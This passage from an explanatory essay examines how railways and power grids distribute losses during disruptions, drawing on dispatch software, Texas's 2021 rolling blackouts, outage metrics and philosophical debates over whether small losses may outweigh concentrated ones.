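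KI Dispo uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions, here in a simulated railway, receives a score for the results and gradually learns to choose actions that score well. It can show a dispatcher the expected effects of an action up to an hour ahead, but the dispatcher keeps full authority to decide. Richta reports that by 2025 DB Regio, Deutsche Bahn's regional train company, was using it in its control centres in Stuttgart and Munich.

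Passenger punctuality may be closer to what travellers care about, but that depends largely on how it is scored. If the score counts only passengers who arrive within a time limit, the software can ignore another hour's wait for someone already late, as the published rates do. A score based on passenger-minutes of delay would include that hour, but could still favour leaving 12 people behind to avoid delaying 300. Deutsche Bahn's two descriptions of KI Dispo give its aim but not its formula.

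Publishing the formula for software that has learned from practice would help, but it would reveal less about the software's choices than it does for ADA-PMB. An optimiser like ADA-PMB searches for the plan with the best score and rejects any plan that breaks a constraint. Software that has learned from practice may choose a worse plan in a situation it has rarely encountered, so a railway also has to test what it does.

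Because the work is divided between the train company and the infrastructure manager, their two tools can also favour different decisions. A company's dispatcher may want to hold a train for 30 connecting passengers, while the infrastructure manager's software may register only that the train is blocking a platform. Unless the company passes on the number of people changing trains, the infrastructure software cannot take their loss into account.

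### Counting passengers

Software that counts passengers avoids some of these errors. *Integrated optimization of train timetables rescheduling and response vehicles* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes software that re-plans a metro line after a blockage. It first chooses which trains to cancel or turn back to minimise passengers' total waiting time. It then sends road vehicles to carry passengers past the closed section, on the routes with the lowest total travel time.

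In tests based on Line 9 of the Beijing metro, stranded passengers could build up at the ends of the closed section at more than 300 a minute if nobody moved them. Choosing the vehicles' routes together cut total travel time by about 7 per cent compared with sending every vehicle by a fixed shortest route. Some passengers' journeys took longer, however, because the software sends some vehicles on detours to keep traffic moving, which saves time for others.

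The total also doesn't show where the losses fall. Liu and colleagues trained software to send out trains from Xi'an during flooding at Zhengzhou, another large Chinese rail hub. The software lost points for turning passengers away and for letting the station overcrowd. It met 62 per cent of demand with 61 per cent of the usual trains. That 62 per cent is a total over nine routes, so every route could have kept about three-fifths of its passengers, or some could have kept nearly all of them and others very few. A rule for sharing the losses would need the figure for each route.

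Sometimes a railway can reduce the loss instead of choosing who bears it. In *Learning-based model predictive control for passenger-oriented train rescheduling with flexible train composition*, the software can also lengthen a train, at a cost, by adding spare units from a depot. People whom a full train left behind may then fit on the next one.

### A limit on missed trains

On a crowded metro line, stopping at every station can be unfair, because trains fill up at the first stations and people further along cannot board. Skipping some early stops leaves room for them.

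Suppose trains hold 100 people and stop at station A and then station B on their way into the city. Before each train, 60 people arrive at A and 60 at B, and nobody gets off at B. If every train stops at both stations, 60 people board each train at A, which leaves room for only 40 at B. The table compares four trains that all stop at both stations with four trains where the third skips A.

| After four trains | All trains stop | Third train skips A |
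|---|---|---|
| Times a passenger was left behind at A | 0 | 80 |
| Times a passenger was left behind at B | 200 | 120 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |
| Most trains missed by one person | 2 | 1 |

Total waiting is the same under both plans, so software that minimises it rates them equally. The plans differ in who waits. If every train stops, B does all the waiting.

*Equity-oriented skip-stopping schedule optimization in an oversaturated urban rail transit network* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents a model that tracks each passenger through time and space and counts the trains they have missed. The model then searches for a stopping pattern that shares the missed trains more evenly, and the study applied it to the Batong Line in Beijing. *A Deep-Learning Based Optimization Approach to Address Stop-Skipping Strategy* (2021) describes the 2018 study's measure of fairness as based on the largest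 number of trains that any passenger misses. Keeping that number low makes some passengers at early stations miss a train they could have caught.

The 2021 study applies stop-skipping to the busiest line of the Tehran metro. Its software predicts the evening rush from the previous four hours of ticket data and minimises total travel time. Passengers' waiting and riding times both fell, but according to the study, skipping can lengthen the journey for some. Because the software minimises only the total, nothing in its objective discourages it from skipping the same quiet station repeatedly.

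A simpler safeguard is a fixed limit on skipping stations. In *Integrated optimization of train stopping plans and timetabling for urban rail transit*, Han, Xue and colleagues (2025) require at least one of any three consecutive trains to stop at each station, and let each train skip at most five stations. Within those limits, their software prioritises stops where platforms are crowded. In a test with ten peak-hour trains on a 17-station line, average waiting time was 10.4 per cent lower than when every train stopped at every station, and the time needed to run all the trains was 9.4 per cent lower.

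Under the rule in Han and colleagues, with trains at most 3 minutes apart, people at a quiet station should see a train stop at least every 9 minutes or so, though it may be too full to board. Shang and colleagues count missed trains, which covers both skipped stops and full trains, but the software must estimate how many people are waiting at each station. The rule in Han and colleagues needs only the list of stops, so a passenger or a regulator could check it from the timetable.

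### Late trains from Stuttgart to Zurich

A railway can also decide in advance which passengers will bear a delay. Deutsche Bahn and SBB run joint services between Stuttgart and Zurich, and construction on the German side often made them late. In July 2025 they announced that severely delayed trains from Germany might end at Singen, near the border. SBB would run a replacement from Schaffhausen to Zurich so that passengers within Switzerland still had a reliable service.

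According to Logan, in *DB improves punctuality of trains to Zurich*, more than 80 per cent of Deutsche Bahn's trains on the route have been on time since December 2025, an increase of 20 per cent, and the companies have kept the measure for 2026. It forces passengers from Stuttgart to Zurich to change trains when theirs is already very late, but spares people travelling from Schaffhausen to Zurich a delay that began in Germany.

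The improvement is hard to interpret without knowing how many trains stopped at Singen and whether the companies counted them as late or left them out. The journey times of through passengers, including those who had to change, would be a better test.

Announcing the rule lets passengers know about it before they book and allow more time, which a decision on the day does not. But people who cross the border by train bear the loss every time.

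### Fewer trains through crowded hubs

Germany is now debating whether to take trains out of the timetable itself. DB InfraGO set up an expert commission, "Robuster Fahrplan" (robust timetable), which was due to begin work on 3 November 2026 and make proposals in the new year. One of its members, the government's former rail commissioner Enak Ferlemann, gave the example of running one reliable long-distance train an hour between Berlin and Hamburg instead of one every 30 minutes.

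The main argument for running fewer trains is congestion. More than 10 per cent of trains in 2025 ran on lines loaded to over 115 per cent of their capacity, and delays from congestion have grown by 150 per cent in ten years, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Schienennetz*. Running fewer trains leaves gaps between them, so a delay to one need not spread to the next. Construction will also occupy track for years, so new capacity cannot solve the problem soon.

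Opponents doubt that running fewer trains would improve punctuality. Dirk Flege, head of the rail lobby group Allianz pro Schiene, warned in Clean Energy Wire's *German rail operator weighs fewer trains in bid to improve punctuality* (2026) that the remaining trains could become too crowded to leave on time. In *Weniger Züge machen den Bahnverkehr nicht pünktlicher* (2025), Flege pointed out that Switzerland, Austria, the Netherlands and Denmark run more trains on their networks than Germany does and are more punctual, and credited this to steady investment in capacity. The comparison shows that a busy network can be punctual, but not that Germany's can be while much of it is under repair.

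Flege also proposes ways to relieve the hubs without losing seats. Two trains could join at a quieter station and pass through the crowded one as a single long train, and some long-distance trains could stop at other stations in the same city. The lobby group's larger worry is that governments may feel less pressure to build if a temporary cut makes the figures look better, and nobody has said how long the cut would last. However, Bahnblogstelle's *Mehr Pünktlichkeit?* (2026) reports that one association in the sector is open to running fewer trains.

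Thinning the timetable spreads the loss more widely than cancelling a late train does. Everyone on the Berlin to Hamburg line would have half as many departures to choose from, but nobody would have a booked train cancelled on the day. The official figures would show only the gain, because they would not count the trains removed from the timetable. To judge such a plan, passengers would need to see the change in their total travel time, including the wait for a less frequent train.

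Running fewer trains would also make each later cancellation worse for passengers. If a half-hourly train does not run, its passengers wait 30 minutes for the next. On an hourly service they wait 60 minutes, and the next train may already be full.

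## Finding out who is cut off: evidence from power shortages

A railway that cancels a train knows which train and roughly how many people had planned to take it, but a grid operator that orders a power cut may know only how many megawatts it asked for, because other companies choose which homes to cut off. In February 2021 Texas was at the centre of the largest deliberate power cut in American history, and researchers had to use satellite images and phone signals to work out who had lost power.

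### From an order to a household

In Texas, ERCOT, the non-profit company that runs most of the state's grid, orders local utilities to cut power during a shortage. Each utility cuts a share of the required megawatts and decides which feeders to disconnect. In a short emergency it rotates the outages, reconnecting the first feeders after a set time and disconnecting others, so that no household is without power for long.

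Utilities keep many feeders out of this rotation. In Texas they protect critical sites such as hospitals, police stations and waterworks, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the official inquiry by the federal energy regulator, FERC, and the body that sets grid reliability standards, NERC. They also hold back feeders with automatic relays, the kind of switch that disconnected a million British customers in 2019, because the relays would have nothing left to cut if a utility had already disconnected those feeders by hand. Texas requires enough relays to cut 25 per cent of demand, in steps, if the frequency keeps falling. A household on a relay feeder is therefore among the first to lose power in a sudden failure, but usually escapes an ordered cut.

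The remaining feeders share the whole cut. Let c be the share of demand on critical feeders, r the share on relay feeders, and d the share that the utility has to cut. Each remaining feeder then has to be off for this fraction of the time:

d / (1 − c − r)

Suppose critical feeders carry 30 per cent of demand and relay feeders 25 per cent, which leaves 45 per cent to rotate.

| Size of the cut, as a share of demand | Hours off per day if every feeder takes a turn | Hours off per day if only 45% of demand rotates |
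|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 10.7 |
| 28% | 6.7 | 14.9 |
| 45% | 10.8 | 24 |

On 15 and 16 February 2021, ERCOT ordered cuts of between 14 and 28 per cent of demand. The 30 per cent share for critical feeders is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. If the share were 40 per cent, a 28 per cent cut would keep the rotating feeders off for about 19 hours a day. Each new exemption lengthens the outage for everyone without one, and the increase is larger when many users are already exempt.

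Lists of protected sites also tend to include some that could manage without power for a while. The criteria of the utility in Lincoln, Nebraska, reprinted by the American Public Power Association, cover hospitals and water pumps, but also the State Capitol, the airport, and nursing homes. State licensing laws already require the nursing homes to have an emergency generator. Lincoln divides its list into two tiers, with the top tier for sites where losing power for more than two hours could have serious consequences. If a shortage deepens, the utility can stop protecting the lower tier before it leaves ordinary households without power all day.

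### Texas in February 2021

Demand on the ERCOT grid reached a winter record of 69,871 MW on the evening of 14 February. Power stations then began to fail in large numbers, because equipment froze or gas ran short. At 1:20 the next morning ERCOT ordered its first cut, of 1,000 MW. The frequency kept falling, to below the level at which generators may disconnect themselves after nine minutes. It stayed there for more than four minutes before the cuts brought it back. If it had stayed there for nine, about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected, and the whole grid might have collapsed.

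ERCOT's orders to cut power reached a peak of 20,000 MW by seven in the evening on 15 February 2021 and lasted nearly three days. Just before midnight on 17 February, ERCOT told utilities to reconnect everyone. FERC and NERC concluded that the operators had been right to order the cuts.

How long a household went without power depended first on which grid served it. The same storm hit the two neighbouring grids, where the cuts were far shorter than in ERCOT. The Southwest Power Pool, to the north, cut at most 2,718 MW, for a little over four hours in all. MISO, to the east, cut 700 MW for less than three hours to deal with a shortage of generation. Both could import power from places the cold had not reached, and MISO at one point imported nearly 13,000 MW. ERCOT's links to other grids carry little more than 1,000 MW.

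Rotation failed at Austin's city utility, Austin Energy. The utility expected its automated system to keep each non-critical circuit on for 15 minutes and then off for 10, which cuts two-fifths of the demand on those circuits at any moment. A larger cut needs longer outages, and a cut equal to all of that demand leaves no circuits to rotate. In a 2011 storm the utility had to shed 158 MW for six hours, according to the Austin Monitor. This time the order was for more than 700 MW and lasted three days. That is about four and a half times the power and, if the order stayed at 700 MW throughout, roughly fifty times the energy.

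The list soon ran out. The utility then disconnected by hand some circuits it had reserved for the automatic relays. It could not easily switch off the network that feeds downtown, so it asked businesses there to use less power, and many did. About 200,000 customers lost power at around two in the morning, and the utility told them this was part of a rolling blackout. Later that day its manager said they could be without power until some time the next day, Tuesday. The utility explained on its website, which the Austin Monitor quotes, that there were "no other available non-critical load circuits" to put into the rotation.

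FERC and NERC report that more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. Other accounts give a similar figure for homes and businesses at the peak of the crisis. *Disaster Response and Equity*, from the National Center for Disaster Preparedness, reports that about 70 per cent of Texans lost power at some point that week, for 42 hours on average, which fits better with a count of homes and businesses than with a count of people.

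The cuts also reached some gas wells and processing plants, which run partly on electricity and supply the grid's gas power stations. Most of the gas facilities that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on any critical list, and ERCOT, which did not choose the feeders, had not foreseen that its orders would reach them. Loss of electricity accounted for a little over a fifth of the fall in gas production, but FERC and NERC could not tell how much of that came from ordered cuts and how much from broken lines. Of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems, 60 per cent already had them before ERCOT ordered any cuts, so the cuts may have worsened the gas shortage but did not start it.

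Texas has since required its regulators to decide which gas facilities count as critical. Under the 2021 law, only a facility that has prepared to run in a weather emergency can qualify. That condition also protects other customers, because exempting a gas well that freezes anyway lengthens their outages without producing any gas.

### The deaths

Insurance Journal (2022) breaks down the state health department's final count of 246 deaths in 77 counties. Extreme cold killed 161 people, and most of those who died of hypothermia were 60 or older. Another 25 died when an existing illness grew worse, for example because the emergency interrupted their dialysis or oxygen. Carbon monoxide killed 19, fires 10 and falls 9. The other 22 died on icy roads, and no change to the power cuts would have prevented those deaths.

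The true total may be much higher. When the state had counted 151 deaths, BuzzFeed estimated that the real figure was probably four or five times as large, or about 600 to 750 (cited in The Texas Tribune, 2022).

These deaths show the harm of concentrating power cuts on some users, but they are not evidence that ERCOT should have ordered smaller cuts, since a collapse of the whole grid could have lasted for weeks. A healthy adult can usually get through an hour without heating, but two days without it in freezing weather can kill an elderly person. If the utilities had rotated the cuts successfully, many of the people who died would have lost some heat but survived.

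### Comparing neighbourhoods

Utilities know which feeders they switched off, but most of the large ones in Texas declined to give reporters a breakdown by neighbourhood. Researchers used other evidence of who had lost power.

Shah et al. (2023), in *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm*, used satellite images of lights at night to compare the brightness of each patch of about 450 metres during the storm with its normal range over the previous year. They treated a patch as without power if it had dimmed past a threshold, which they set by matching their totals to the utilities' counts for whole counties. They then grouped the patches into census block groups, which in Texas usually have fewer than 2,000 people.

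Lee, Maron and Mostafavi (2022), in *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm*, studied the 786 census tracts of Harris County, which includes Houston. They asked for outage records but did not get them, so they measured how far mobile phone activity fell below its January level. Phone activity falls when batteries die, masts fail or people leave home.

Two other comparisons use counts from utilities. *Equitable Community Resilience* (Nejat, Solitare and colleagues) examines how quickly each Texas county recovered. *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts* (Skibell and Lee, 2021) uses Austin Energy's figures by ZIP code for the morning of 16 February.

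| Evidence | Unit | Result for race | Result for income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite lights, all Texas, 15–18 February | Census block group | Minority areas 1.5 to 3 times as likely to lose power as mostly white ones | Richer areas more likely to lose power |
| Phone activity, Harris County, February | Census tract | Minority tracts had more and longer outages | Poorer tracts had more and longer outages |
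| Utility counts, all Texas, 18–21 February | County | Whiter counties recovered faster | Richer counties recovered faster |
| Utility counts, Austin, morning of 16 February | ZIP code | Not compared across the city | No significant link |

The studies broadly agree about race, but the size of the gap is less certain. An early version of the satellite study, announced in UMass Amherst's *Frozen Out* soon after the storm, put the gap at a factor of four, and the published paper lowered it to between 1.5 and 3. Lee and colleagues tested whether the typical tract differed between groups, which does not show how much more likely one group was to lose power.

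The studies disagree about income, and the Austin figures suggest one reason. In two ZIP codes of East Austin, long home to poorer Black and Latino residents, between 62 and 77 per cent of customers had lost power, compared with 8 per cent in the neighbouring downtown ZIP code. But in a few other areas, including wealthy suburbs on the city's southern edges, the figure was between 89 and 100 per cent. A statewide study includes many such suburbs, so higher income can go with more outages even where a poor inner district fares much worse than its neighbour.

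Each of these measures has weaknesses. Clouds hid between 37 and 68 per cent of Texas from the satellite on each of the four nights, and a fifth of the state was never clearly visible. Snow doubled the brightness of the remaining images until Shah et al. corrected for it. They checked their method on El Paso, which had the storm but few outages, and it found only 1.7 per cent of customers without power. The phone data can mislead because people who can afford a hotel leave when the heating fails, so a quiet neighbourhood may be one without power or one whose residents had the money to go.

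### Ordered cuts and broken lines

Customers in Texas lost power both because utilities cut them off and because ice brought down lines. Satellite and phone data can't show which cause was responsible, although a rule for sharing cuts can change only the outages that utilities impose.

Nejat and colleagues measured recovery between 18 and 21 February, after ERCOT had told utilities to reconnect everyone. FERC and NERC attribute the outages that remained on 18 February to ice damage and to equipment that staff had to switch back on by hand. The faster recovery of richer and whiter counties is therefore mainly evidence about repairs rather than about the ordered cuts. By noon on 20 February, power had returned to 99.6 per cent of affected households in Collin County, the richest in Texas by household income, but to less than 48 per cent in Nacogdoches County, one of the poorest. The satellite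 study also includes one night after the ordered cuts had ended, though Shah et al. attribute most of the interruptions to load shedding.

Storms cause unequal outages without any order from a grid operator. *Hurricane power outage burden lands unequally*, a satellite study of 30 Atlantic storms, found gaps between neighbourhoods that appeared before repairs had begun. Nobody chose which homes lost power, so the cause must be something like older lines or greater exposure to wind. A utility can reduce such gaps by strengthening lines. To reduce a gap caused by ordered cuts, it has to change the list of feeders it disconnects, which costs less and takes effect at the next shortage.

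Switching records would settle the question of who is cut off, because a utility can log when it opened each feeder and who ordered it. A regulator could then compare only the ordered cuts, leaving out other outages.

### Unequal cuts that nobody intended

Suppose a city has 100 feeders in mostly white districts and 100 in mostly minority districts. Sixty feeders in the first group and 30 in the second supply hospitals, police stations or other critical sites. In a severe shortage, the utility disconnects every feeder without a critical site, which cuts off 40 per cent of the feeders in the mostly white districts and 70 per cent of those in the mostly minority districts. Although the utility did not consider race, people in minority districts are then 1.75 times as likely to lose power, which is within the range that Shah et al. found.

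Alison Silverstein, an energy consultant whom Skibell and Lee interviewed, thinks something like this happened across Texas. Homes near a hospital keep their power because the same feeder serves them. Feeders without critical sites tend to have more low-income residents. In Austin, a 1928 city ordinance set up a "Negro District" east of downtown, and local leaders trace the shortage of critical facilities there to segregation.

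There is also evidence against this explanation. Shah et al. found that having a critical facility lowered a block group's chance of losing power by only about 16 per cent, which they considered too little to account for the racial gap. Their test is rough, because a feeder can run through several block groups and protect homes far from the facility. But in some Austin ZIP codes with hospitals, more than half of customers still lost power. Exempt feeders probably explain part of the gap, but nobody has yet measured how much.

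Software does not remove this kind of bias. Austin's automated system used a list that people had drawn up years earlier, partly after the 2011 storm. A controller that uses such a list will cut off the same neighbourhoods in every severe shortage, and its logs will record that it followed the rules.

Outages of the same length also do more harm to poorer households. These households are more likely to live in old, badly insulated buildings that cool quickly, and less likely to own a generator or have money for a hotel.

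Cutting off fewer homes at a time would help make outages shorter and fairer. According to KUT (2021), Austin Energy has since installed switches that divide a circuit, so it can cut off 50 homes at a time instead of 100. If a hospital is on one half of the circuit, the utility can still include the other half in rotating outages. A utility manager could not say definitely whether the city was now better prepared for a storm like the one in February. Smart meters could in principle disconnect single homes, but Joshua Rhodes of the University of Texas told Skibell and Lee that the systems behind them could handle only a couple of thousand requests a day, while the February cuts would have needed millions.

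### California and South Africa

California's grid operator ordered rotating outages twice in mid-August 2020, during a heat wave. On 14 August it cut about 1,000 MW, around 2 per cent of demand, and some 490,000 customers lost power for between 15 minutes and two and a half hours. The next evening about 320,000 customers lost power, none for much more than 90 minutes. A cut that small can be rotated even when many feeders are exempt, and the shortage ended each night as the air cooled. California's utilities also switch off lines to prevent wildfires, but those cuts are of a different kind and repeatedly affect the same rural areas. The August outages show that rotation works in a brief shortage, but they provide little evidence about how it would work in one lasting three days.

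Eskom, South Africa's state-owned utility, has for years shed load in numbered stages, each of which adds about 1,000 MW to the cut. Published timetables show when each area will lose power at each stage. At stage 1, an area can expect up to three two-hour cuts in four days, and at stage 4 up to twelve, or about six hours a day. Families can therefore cook before a cut. Residents of Austin could not plan this way because their utility did not know when the power would return.

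Some customers can lose more power than others even when cuts follow a timetable. Cape Town has at times spared its own customers a stage or two of cuts by running a hydroelectric plant that stores water for the purpose. Eskom also makes cuts outside the timetable, called load reduction, at peak hours in areas where illegal connections overload the equipment. These areas are mostly poor townships, and residents who pay their bills lose power along with those who do not.

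### Whether to cut data centres first

Grid operators can shed load without cutting off homes by disconnecting very large customers. If a household uses 4 kW on a freezing evening, disconnecting one data centre drawing 100 MW saves as much power as disconnecting 25,000 households. A site that size usually has its own connection to the high-voltage network, so the operator can switch it off without cutting off its neighbours. Many data centres also have backup generators.

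Senate Bill 6, which Texas adopted in June 2025, requires customers that use 75 MW or more and connect after the end of 2025 to have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them during load shedding. Critical gas and industrial sites are exempt. When ERCOT expects to order cuts, it can also have large customers with substantial backup generation run it or reduce their use. In January 2026, as a winter storm approached, the US Department of Energy separately authorised ERCOT to call on backup generators at data centres and other large sites.

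The law makes it possible to cut power to large sites, but the protocols that ERCOT and the utilities write under it determine the order in which those sites and ordinary feeders lose power. The rule on disconnection equipment also doesn't apply to sites that were already connected. Cutting power to data centres alone could not have covered a shortage like that of 2021, since it would have taken 200 sites of 100 MW each.

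The main argument for cutting data centres first is that a company that stops a computing job loses money and can usually run the job later, while a household may lose heating in dangerous cold. New data centres also add to the demand that makes shortages more likely. But some data centres run services that hospitals, banks or emergency call centres rely on, and an operator cannot tell from outside which machines matter. A site that has to shut down without warning may also lose work that an hour's notice would have saved.

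Advance notice answers part of that objection. In February 2021 both Austin and Lincoln warned large customers before disconnecting them, and Lincoln did this so that they could shut down normally. A data centre could also tell the utility in advance how much of its load is essential and how much can stop. Owners who want to be paid for being disconnected first can sign contracts like those that the grid operator PJM called on in July 2026. A mandatory rule is needed only if too few owners sign.

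### What the averages hide

The outage figure that utilities most commonly publish is the system average interruption duration index (SAIDI), which is the total hours that customers were without power divided by the number of customers. SAIFI, the frequency index, is the total number of interruptions customers experienced divided by the number of customers. Dividing SAIDI by SAIFI gives CAIDI, the average length of an interruption. None of the three shows whether the same people lose power every time.

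Two less common measures are based on individual customers' interruptions. CEMI is the share of customers who had at least a given number of interruptions in a year, and CELID is the share who had an interruption of at least a given length. The table applies all five measures to a utility with 1,000 customers, with a total loss of 2,000 customer-hours in each case.

| Measure | Everyone is off once, for 2 hours | 100 customers are off ten times, for 2 hours each time | 50 customers are off once, for 40 hours |
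|---|---|---|---|
| SAIDI | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| SAIFI | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| CAIDI | 2 hours | 2 hours | 40 hours |
| CEMI (three or more interruptions) | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| CELID (8 hours or longer) | 0% | 0% | 5% |

SAIDI is the same in all three cases. SAIFI is lowest in the third, where 50 households go without power for nearly two days, so a controller that minimised the number of interruptions would choose that case. The first two cases have the same values for all three averages, and only CEMI shows that in one of them a tenth of the customers had all the interruptions.

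The eight-hour limit in the table matches the one in *Spatiotemporal distribution of power outages with climate events and social vulnerability*, a study of 2,447 American counties between 2018 and 2020, which treats outages of that length as medically relevant because some people depend on electrical equipment at home. More than 70 per cent of the counties had at least one such outage. Some counties, many of them in Louisiana and Arkansas, had both frequent long outages and high social or medical vulnerability.

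CEMI and CELID still do not show who the customers are. Two utilities can each report that 5 per cent of customers had a long interruption, even if those customers are scattered across the city in one case and all live in the same district in the other. To see the difference, a regulator needs figures for each feeder, with ordered cuts listed separately from outages caused by storms.

Many utilities also publish a version of these indices that leaves out "major event days", when an extreme storm or similar emergency pushes the outage total far above normal. This is reasonable, since one hurricane would otherwise obscure the effects of a year of ordinary maintenance. But if 70 per cent of Texans went without power for 42 hours on average, the SAIDI for that week alone was about 29 hours, and the adjusted version would leave most of it out.

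## Deciding whether a large total may outweigh a concentrated loss

With better figures, a regulator could see who lost what on each train or feeder, but would still have to decide whether the gains to everyone else justified the heaviest losses. Philosophers have argued for half a century about when many small losses can outweigh a large one. Most of their examples are about rescuing people, but their competing answers lead to different choices on a railway or a grid.

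In the ten-train example, cancelling the late train delays its 60 passengers by 40 more minutes each and saves 900 other people 4 minutes each. Now suppose a city of 20 districts, each with 1,000 homes, is short of power in freezing weather. The utility can disconnect one district for 48 hours, or every district in turn for 3 hours. Rotating the cuts causes a slightly larger total loss, because the heaters in a reconnected district all start at once and the utility has to cut a little more to supply them.

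| | One district is off | Every district takes a turn |
|---|---|---|
| Homes that lose power | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Hours without power for each | 48 | 3 |
| Total home-hours | 48,000 | 60,000 |

Software that minimises home-hours will disconnect one district.

### Adding up every loss

Utilitarians hold that the best action is the one that produces the largest sum of well-being. Minimising passenger-minutes or home-hours lost is different, because it adds up time instead of well-being. The danger of losing heat grows faster than the length of the cut, so a 48-hour cut can be much more than 16 times as bad as a 3-hour one. A utilitarian who counted the harm would probably rotate the cuts among homes.

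The same correction can reverse the railway's decision. Running the late train causes 4,800 passenger-minutes of delay, or 80 for each of the 60 people whom a cancellation would strand. If an hour on the platform is worse for them than 80 minutes of ordinary delay, the railway should run the train.

Utilitarians also need a reason to add up losses across people. Harsanyi (1955) gave the best-known one in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain it with little mathematics in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. The argument assumes that individuals and society should both judge a risky option by its expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. It also assumes Ex-Ante Pareto, the principle that if one option is at least as good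 as another for every person, given the chances each of them faces, then it is at least as good overall.

Two passengers are enough to show the central step. Suppose Ann and Bob each have an even chance of an hour's delay. In one version, a single coin toss delays both of them or neither. In another, the toss delays exactly one of them. Ann's chances are the same in both versions, and so are Bob's, so by Ex-Ante Pareto the versions are equally good. Let D stand for how bad a delay is, with zero for delaying nobody. Then

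½ · D(both) + ½ · 0 = ½ · D(Ann) + ½ · D(Bob)

D(both) = D(Ann) + D(Bob)

The same reasoning applies to any number of people, so on these assumptions the badness of an outcome is the sum of how bad it is for each person.

Someone who cares about equality can reject the first line. Ann and Bob always end up equal if the coin delays both or neither, but never if it delays exactly one. Someone who prefers equal results will therefore prefer the first arrangement, even though Ann and Bob each have the same chance of delay either way, and so will not accept Ex-Ante Pareto.

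A second objection is that Harsanyi's utilities, which come from people's choices between risks, may not also measure well-being. Even if they do, the theorem supports adding up how much each person minds a loss. It does not support adding up the minutes lost unless everyone minds the sixtieth minute exactly as much as the first.

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's paper, Diamond (1967) argued against using expected utility for society's choices. Suppose a railway has track for only one of two equally full trains, A and B, and the passengers on each would lose the same amount if it were cancelled. If society judges by expected utility, tossing a coin is no better than simply cancelling A, because both results of the toss are equally bad. Yet the toss seems fairer, since it gives the passengers on A a chance of travelling.

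Harsanyi's defenders can answer that being passed over without a chance is itself a loss, which the sum should include. This preserves the theorem, but a controller that follows it would have to record how it chose the train as well as how long people waited.

### Whether numbers count at all

If small losses always add up, enough of them will outweigh any single large loss. Kelleher (2014), in *Relevance and Non-Consequentialist Aggregation*, points out that this would permit letting one person die to cure enough mild headaches. Most philosophers who reject that conclusion still think numbers matter, though Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*, did not.

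In Taurek's main case, David needs all of a scarce drug to survive, while five other people need only a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin, because each of the six would lose everything by dying and nobody would suffer all five deaths. On his view, fifty people's headaches do not add up to anyone having a migraine. By the same reasoning, the 900 railway passengers' lost minutes cannot be added together to outweigh the losses of the 60, since none of the 900 loses more than four minutes.

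Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that suffering can be added up across people for the same reason it can be added up within one life. A person who would rather have one migraine than fifty headaches is comparing totals. Fifty people with one headache each suffer about as much in total as one person with fifty headaches, although no one feels all of it.

Taurek also argued that David could permissibly save himself rather than the five, and concluded that a stranger may save David too. Parfit replied that people may give some priority to their own lives, but a rescuer with nothing to lose has no such excuse. A dispatcher is in the rescuer's position. A passenger on the late train may want it to run whatever happens to the others, but the dispatcher has no personal stake to justify the same preference.

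Taurek claimed that a coin toss shows equal concern for everyone. Parfit answered that counting heads does too: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, add that Taurek's own remedy depends on comparing people, because no single person enjoys the equality of the chances, just as no single person suffers the total loss. If equality across people can matter, so can the number of people saved. They conclude that both matter, and which one should decide depends on the case.

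*Never Just Save the Few* adds a practical argument for anyone still unsure whether the number of people affected matters. If it doesn't, helping the larger group is no worse than helping the smaller, and if it does, helping the larger group is better. So when two trains are equally late and their passengers would each lose an hour, a dispatcher has good reason to cancel the emptier one. The argument is weaker when the losses are unequal, because there may then be a strong reason to help the smaller group.

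### Comparing people one at a time

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers a way to compare unequal losses without adding them up. Roughly, an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject every principle that would allow it. *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity* (Munoz-Dardé, 2019) explains that these objections must rest on what a principle means for individuals, so the objections of many people cannot be added together. The decision-maker instead compares the strongest individual complaint on each side.

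*Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) reprints Scanlon's best-known illustration, which is set in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has fallen on Jones, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Freeing him would mean switching off the transmitter for 15 minutes during a World Cup match with an hour left. His injury will not get worse if the rescuers wait. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable.

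Comparing complaints clearly favours running the late train. A passenger on that train would lose 40 more minutes if the railway cancelled it, and nobody else would lose more than 4 minutes if it ran. The utility should rotate the power cut, because 45 more hours without heat is a far stronger complaint than 3 hours.

But the answer for the trains stays the same however many people are behind the late one. If the late train held up 90,000 people for 4 minutes each, they would lose 6,000 hours in total so that 60 people could save 40 hours. Few passengers would want a railway run this way. Bertram doubts that most people even share Scanlon's judgement about the match. The case for Jones is strong because he is in agony, whereas a passenger on a cancelled train usually suffers only boredom and a late arrival.

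Comparing complaints allows short emergency cuts that save the whole grid, such as Britain's in 2019, because customers who would have lost power anyway have only a weak complaint.

### Adding only comparable losses

Many people think that saving enough people from paralysis can matter more than saving one person from death, but that preventing mild headaches cannot, however many people are spared. Tomlin (2017) calls this view limited aggregation and traces several versions of it in *On Limited Aggregation*. Scanlon lets numbers count when the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. Frances Kamm's Principle of Irrelevant Utilities excludes small gains and losses when other people have much more at stake.

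The most detailed version is Aggregate Relevant Claims, a rule set out in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014). Everyone with something at stake has a claim to help. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off they would be without help. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The decision-maker then adds up the strengths of the claims that count and chooses the option that satisfies the largest total.

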